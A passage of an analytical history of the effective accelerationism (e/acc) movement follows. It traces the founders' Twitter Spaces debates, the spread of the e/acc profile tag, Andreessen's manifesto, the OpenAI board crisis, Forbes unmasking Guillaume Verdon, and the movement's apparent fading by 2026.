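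Masad and Grimes argued about the same issue on 12 March, according to the second set of notes on diyhpl.us. Masad recalled that OpenAI had at first withheld GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of spam and other harms, then released it without disaster. He thought such caution had delayed progress by three years, and now a programmer had LLaMA running on a MacBook. Grimes answered that a year had passed between the leak of her home address and the arrival of someone who wanted to kill her, so a few quiet days after a release proved little. She also wondered what else might soon run on a laptop. Bayeslord agreed that there was "a lot of nuance" about the timing of releases.

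### Chips

The founders worried more about computer chips than about software. Bayeslord said people had suggested licences for training models, and he called chip supply "the most fragile point in the whole stack". He then joked about a regulator of matrix multiplication that would keep algorithms in phase 3 trials. Jezos feared an invasion of Taiwan, whose factories make most of the best chips, and feared that Nvidia would one day sell only to "priesthood approved orgs". He wanted someone to build computers from entirely different materials, and his own company was trying to do roughly that.

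The fragility is also the best argument for controls. Bostrom writes that restricting materials and equipment works well against some threats but fails when the ingredients are widely available. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, so a government could keep track of large training runs without making anyone wear a camera. People who fear mass surveillance might even prefer this. On 12 March Bayeslord predicted that a licence for powerful chips would backfire. The laptop version of LLaMA showed one limit of such controls, since restricting chips can slow the training of a new model but hardly affects one already in circulation.

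### Violence

Late in the conversation Andreessen asked what might turn the dispute violent. He had worked in technology during the bombing campaign of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and said he had not opened physical mail since. He argued that a person who literally believed the world was about to end would do anything to prevent it. Jezos pointed out that e/accs and effective altruists went to the same parties and got on well, though he joked that killing Bayeslord had become an EA "cause area".

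Andreessen's argument has some force, but it concerns how dangerous a belief is, and a dangerous belief can still be true. Nor does fearing extinction necessarily lead someone to support violence, since they may think it is wrong or would only discredit the cause. The same argument could also apply to accelerationists who think that slower growth means death.

Bayeslord addressed that last possibility, saying "I disavow any and all physical violence in the name of e/acc". Bayeslord argued that the movement did not need force because acceleration was happening anyway, "baked into how the universe operates". Bayeslord also hoped that if an attack happened, people would try to understand it and otherwise give it as little attention as possible.

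### Opponents and uneasy friends

The founders did face an opponent eight days later. Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), a podcast episode of 11 March, brought them together with the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz, who argued for taking AI safety seriously. The founders' ideas took up most of the first 56 minutes of the recording, which ran for more than two hours. Ten minutes of pushback followed, and then an 18-minute chapter called "The case for AI safety".

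Several later chapters returned to themes from the Andreessen Space. One was about upgrading civilisation's infrastructure, the aim of alpha dissipation, and another was about whether society would "botch AI like we botched nuclear". But at the two-hour mark the speakers took up a question that nobody had asked Andreessen, whether humans are now in the position the Neanderthals were in when they faced modern humans. The question is awkward for people who trust in evolutionary competition, because natural selection worked in that case and the Neanderthals died out.

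Grimes, who spoke with the founders the next day, was friendly to the movement but uneasy about it. She complained that jokes meant for a small circle were now reaching strangers, who took them literally. "You are freaking people out," she told them. She said that talk of the futility of stopping the train was alarming people at nonprofits, who might then demand the regulation that e/acc opposed, and that she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to push for it. She also said that people at parties now apologised before suggesting that researchers should understand how their models work. She proposed slowing AI slightly and speeding up work on human intelligence.

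Jezos refused to soften his tone. He said that executives at the biggest AI companies listened to Yudkowsky's side, whereas the founders were "just some anons on twitter", and added, "I don't think we will want to chill, to be honest." Bayeslord was more conciliatory, calling alignment work part of building good tools and praising the AI company Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In the statement on alignment that The New Atlantis quotes, Bayeslord called the work "reliability engineering" and said e/acc wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

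This position is consistent, since one can support safety research and oppose licences. But "reliability engineering" is narrower than what many safety researchers mean by alignment. They also want to know whether a system much smarter than its makers would keep doing what they intended, and years of reliable performance from a product don't necessarily answer that question.

Less famous critics may have fared worse. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum who had listened to Jezos and other supporters in Spaces described their outlook as a kind of entropy worship. The user wrote that when someone objected that the direction of the universe is not automatically good, the supporters did not address the point but argued that fighting the universe was useless because you would lose. The account is hostile, and the user worried about being uncharitable, but it is believable because Bayeslord had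 given Andreessen much the same reason for not needing violence.

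## From profile tag to public label, 2023 to 2026

During 2023, people who had never spoken in a Space began putting "e/acc" after their names on Twitter. By the summer, enough technology executives were doing it that Business Insider explained the tag to its readers, in a 28 July article whose headline named Marc Andreessen as a convert. In March he had still doubted whether he was a full e/acc. On 7 September, The Irish Times reported that Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, had both added the tag to their profiles.

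In The New Atlantis, Asparouhova lists three more people whose attention e/acc had caught: Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion; Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of Intercom; and the science investor Jim O'Neill. But she says only that "some" of the people on her list used the tag, so these three may not have. Baker-White wrote in December that "several dozen" Silicon Valley luminaries besides Andreessen and Tan had begun to align themselves with the movement, but did not explain how she had counted them.

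### Why a tag spreads

Adding "e/acc" to a name takes a few seconds. Twitter shows a user's display name above every post and reply, so readers see the tag whatever the user is writing about. Curious readers look up what it means, and sympathetic ones find people to follow.

People could also use the tag without agreeing on doctrine. In an informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova reports, effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés's essay for the newsletter Dirt, quotes a Twitter user who called the label "pronouns for tech people". It also quotes the design and media theorist Ruby Justice Thelot, who compared such labels to naming your university in your profile. Thelot thought people want to belong to something larger that reflects well on them, and that a common enemy made this label even more attractive.

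Anyone could add the tag to a profile, so it revealed little about the person using it. Andreessen and Tan help decide which startups get money, so a founder looking for investment had a reason to display "e/acc" even without having read about the movement's thermodynamic arguments. Nobody knows how many did. Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer who noticed the tag spreading, told Santiago Cortés that people who felt aligned with the movement strongly identified as "builders" or founders. That description could fit both sincere believers and people who used the tag out of ambition.

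### The autumn of 2023

The Information published a long report on the movement on 7 October, with "It's a Cult" in its headline. Nine days later Andreessen posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which The Ankler, a newsletter about Hollywood, says "mainstreamed" e/acc. The essay is about 5,200 words long. It opens with "We are being lied to" and describes as lies the claims that technology takes jobs, lowers wages and increases inequality. It does not use the phrase "effective accelerationism", but one section is called "The Techno-Capital Machine", and its closing list of "patron saints" includes Nick Land, Jezos and Bayeslord.

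Andreessen's reasoning is more conventional than that of the *Notes* and does not depend on a claim about entropy. He argues that a strong society needs economic growth and that, with population growth slowing and natural resources limited, better technology is the only dependable source of growth left.

In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, a feature for The Independent, Dodds quotes his most extreme claim, that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but people stopped that AI from existing. But haste can kill people too, so the accusation only holds if we already know which course would kill more.

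According to Mother Jones, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein felt compelled to answer the manifesto in his first column after three months of leave. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), he called its outlook "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", arguing that contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth. Grimes had given the founders similar advice in March.

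Supporters also began to meet in person. *The Automation Race*, a reprint of Roose's New York Times column of 10 December, describes a party called "Keep AI Open" that drew hundreds of people to a San Francisco nightclub on 6 November. One banner read "Accelerate or Die", so the slogan was in use before the newspaper headline of January 2024. Verdon's company, Extropic, co-sponsored the event. Grimes played a DJ set but told people she "deeply" disagreed with the movement's ideas and had wanted to perform in "enemy territory" to encourage discussion.

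Eleven days after the party, on Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back in the job by the following Tuesday. The Free Press and many supporters presented the dispute as an ideological contest between effective altruists and e/acc. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday (Lichtenberg, 2023, *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*). Jezos wrote that effective altruists had always planned to infiltrate the company, and advised his followers to make sure their own boards were "e/acc-friendly".

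A person familiar with the board's thinking gave Dodds a different account, saying that the directors had mainly worried that Altman was centralising power and insulating himself from oversight, and that fear of extinction had played little part. Someone close to the board had reason to make the decision sound ordinary, but later reports that employees had accused Altman of dishonesty support this account. E/acc still benefited from the affair because so many people believed it was about e/acc.

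### Forbes names Verdon

Baker-White identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon in a Forbes article on 1 December. She and her colleagues had first matched details Jezos gave about himself with public facts about Verdon. Catalin Grigoras, director of the National Center for Media Forensics, then compared recordings of Jezos with talks by Verdon. Forbes reported that the speaker in one recording was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else.

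Forensic scientists usually use such a number only to compare how well the recordings fit one speaker with how well they fit two different speakers. The chance of having found the right man also depends on how many others it could have been. If Forbes had picked Verdon blindly from eight billion people, the odds would still have been about 2,700 to 1 against his being the right man. If the biographical clues had already narrowed the field to a thousand, the odds would have been nearly 3,000 to 1 in favour. Verdon then confirmed that he ran the account.

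Forbes said it was revealing Jezos's name in the public interest because his influence was growing. That reason is weak on its own, since it would justify unmasking any popular anonymous writer. The article contained a better reason, which was that Jezos was attacking people who wanted to slow AI down while Verdon ran a company that made AI hardware, and readers of the account could not see the connection.

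Verdon had not wanted the exposure, but the next day he posted a photograph of himself under his real name. He had told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that Jezos's intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified". The founders also responded on the Moment of Zen podcast, and by the end of the month Verdon was discussing e/acc with Lex Fridman under his own name, though Bayeslord remained pseudonymous.

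Forbes reported that Jezos had 50,000 followers, and Santiago Cortés, writing just afterwards, reported 67,100. The Forbes article may well have brought him some of the additional followers, although its round figure could have been out of date when it was published. Roose thought the unmasking had removed some of the mystique but had not dampened the followers' enthusiasm.

### What made it grow

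Different events seem to account for different stages of e/acc's growth. The movement had only a small following in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Because the two events happened within three weeks of each other, it is impossible to distinguish their effects by timing alone.

FTX's collapse embarrassed effective altruism but also made it famous. As White notes in Citation Needed, many people outside Silicon Valley first heard of the movement through Bankman-Fried. That made e/acc's parody of the name more effective, though the fraud gave nobody a reason to want faster AI. A year after the collapse, Lichtenberg was still using Bankman-Fried to explain the pun.

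ChatGPT probably mattered more. Asparouhova writes that rich entrepreneurs had previously supported AI safety research "the way a prominent financier might support the arts". Once the public could use a powerful chatbot, AI safety researchers became prominent voices in a dispute about a real product, and people who disliked their caution had something specific to oppose.

The pause letter gave e/acc an even clearer opponent. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. "Decel" could now refer to named people with a specific proposal. The letter can't have drawn in Andreessen and Masad, though, because they had joined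 the founders in a Space almost three weeks earlier.

The involvement of famous investors best explains the press coverage. Roose says he first heard of e/acc around the end of 2022 and dismissed it as technologists turning "warmed-over Ayn Rand into edgy memes". But a few months later, he says, people like Andreessen began to appear in the Spaces. Business Insider and The Irish Times both featured Andreessen prominently in their reports. E/acc gained his audience and probably gave him a new name for opinions he already held, as he had been publishing essays in praise of technology since 2011.

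The OpenAI crisis came after the tags, the manifesto and the nightclub, and it reached people who had followed none of them. White says the phrase began to enter the mainstream during the crisis. The philosopher Émile Torres writes in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that Altman's return gave the movement "a burst of momentum".

Asparouhova argues that e/acc appealed to technologists who had nothing to do with AI because it offered them a way to be proud of their work again, after the public backlash of the late 2010s had left many in the industry ashamed of it and searching for meaning in it. Dan Hendrycks gave Dodds a less kind version of the same idea, calling e/acc a "balm" for researchers whose well-paid work automates other people's jobs. Both accounts fit Bayeslord's claim that the founders had uncovered a belief many people already held, though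 it may have been closer to a mood than a belief.

### Forks and a thinner meaning

As the tag spread, users made their own versions of it, many of them jokes. On 7 September 2023, @tekbog suggested testing whether someone was really Beff Jezos by asking them to "name 10 e/acc forks". Santiago Cortés counted at least seven. The most serious was d/acc, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The "d" stands for "defensive", among other things, and the idea is to speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers.

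Meanwhile, the original label was becoming less specific. Verdon told Forbes that the goal was to increase the scale of civilisation "as measured in terms of its energy production and consumption", and he was open to machines carrying it on. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who organised an e/acc gathering of about 65 people, agreed with him and told Dodds that building AI followed from the "thermodynamic will of the universe". But Nick Davidov, an investor in AI companies, said he saw e/acc as a way to solve present-day problems. He thought growth would produce the resources to repair any harm progress caused. Tan took the label to mean technological optimism. In January 2024, Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* described the movement's "simple mission" as fighting people who slowed technology down.

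As a result, critics and supporters often argued about different things. Peter Park, an AI researcher at MIT, told Roose that e/acc was a "dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI". This is a fair objection to some of what Jezos wrote. Davidov could reasonably have replied that it did not apply to him, although by using the same label he lent support to Jezos.

Older accelerationists complained of dilution. Samo Burja had called the word a buzzword as early as 2022, and the writer Thomas Murphy later described e/acc as a diluted Nick Land. Land himself has expressed support for the movement. The complaint accurately describes Davidov's position, an ordinary case for economic growth that doesn't draw on Land's ideas. But a version that included Land's indifference to human survival would surely have appealed to fewer founders and investors.

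Supporters also had little to do, because the doctrine was thin. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who hoped to find allies in e/acc, told Dodds that it seemed to have no conferences, meetings or foundations. The movement did hold meetings, such as Pandey's gathering and the nightclub party, but Collins was right that it had built hardly any institutions.

### Bayeslord in essays and podcasts

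By early 2024 Bayeslord was explaining e/acc in more conventional formats, often with other people. Bayeslord and Asparouhova wrote an essay on it for the online magazine Pirate Wires, and on 9 February they discussed the movement with host Erik Torenberg in Upstream's *E45* (2024), a podcast episode of about 90 minutes. They talked about leadership in e/acc, spent nearly half an hour on its philosophy, and ended with a segment on "Phase Two and Beyond".

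Asparouhova gave Bayeslord a co-author who used her real name and was known for her writing about technology. Their collaboration also matters when reading her history of the movement, published that same winter in The New Atlantis, because it shows that she was a sympathetic participant as well as an observer. That may be why she treats the founders' account of their motives so gently.

The *Upstream* episode is Bayeslord's latest dated appearance that is easy to trace. Bayeslord may have remained active afterward, but Spaces often leave no public recording and old posts are hard to find. Verdon, who had a company to promote and whose identity was already public, has been much easier to follow.

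### Dead, or no longer needed

The label took on a party-political meaning in November 2024. After Donald Trump won the presidential election, Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name when he commented on the result, and other technology investors looked forward to lighter regulation. Some observers later thought the investors had made a bad bargain. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* used the movement's own insult, "decel", to argue that accelerationists had damaged their cause.

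By 2026, people who had once followed e/acc were describing it as dead or mostly dead. In online discussions among rationalists, they recalled large e/acc meetups in London that no longer took place, and said the term had almost vanished from X and technology podcasts. These are impressions, since nobody seems to have counted the profile tags from year to year. A few people in the same discussions replied that they still held e/acc views and knew many others who did, though not all of them used the name.

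They also disagreed about the cause. Some thought e/acc had faded because it had won, leaving its supporters with no regulators to rebel against. This is hard to reconcile with 404 Media's complaint, unless the supporters had only cared about rules for AI. Others pointed out that enthusiasm for AI no longer set anyone apart once everybody was using it, and that many former enthusiasts now worried about their own jobs. A simpler explanation is that supporting e/acc had always taken little effort, since people could add or remove the tag in seconds, and could drop it without changing an opinion or telling anyone.

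Verdon has not given up the name. In July 2026 the physicist Steve Hsu released a long interview with him, recorded in collaboration with the makers of the documentary *Machine God*. Hsu lists a chapter on the debate about pausing AI and another, about 23 minutes long, on e/acc's physics, so Verdon was evidently still arguing from thermodynamics four years after the *Notes*. Deep Tech Week's *Beff Jezos*, an undated speaker's page, also bills him under his old pseudonym and describes e/acc as a "viral counter-movement" against doomers.

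None of this shows that he still has many followers. Film-makers and journalists who cover AI safety need someone to argue the other side, and a physicist with a famous pseudonym and a cosmic theory is more memorable than an engineer who isn't worried. One of Hsu's readers commented that he had briefly thought Jeff Bezos was on the podcast.

E/acc's hostility to effective altruism has lasted better than the tag. *P(doom)*, an opinion piece for Imperial College London's student newspaper (Mathur, 2026), describes a picture that an X account linked to the US Department of War posted on 16 September 2026. It showed Trump with a raised fist over the Pentagon and the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Regulars of the early Spaces would have recognised the joke, but the post is weak evidence of e/acc's influence because effective altruists had many other enemies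 by then.
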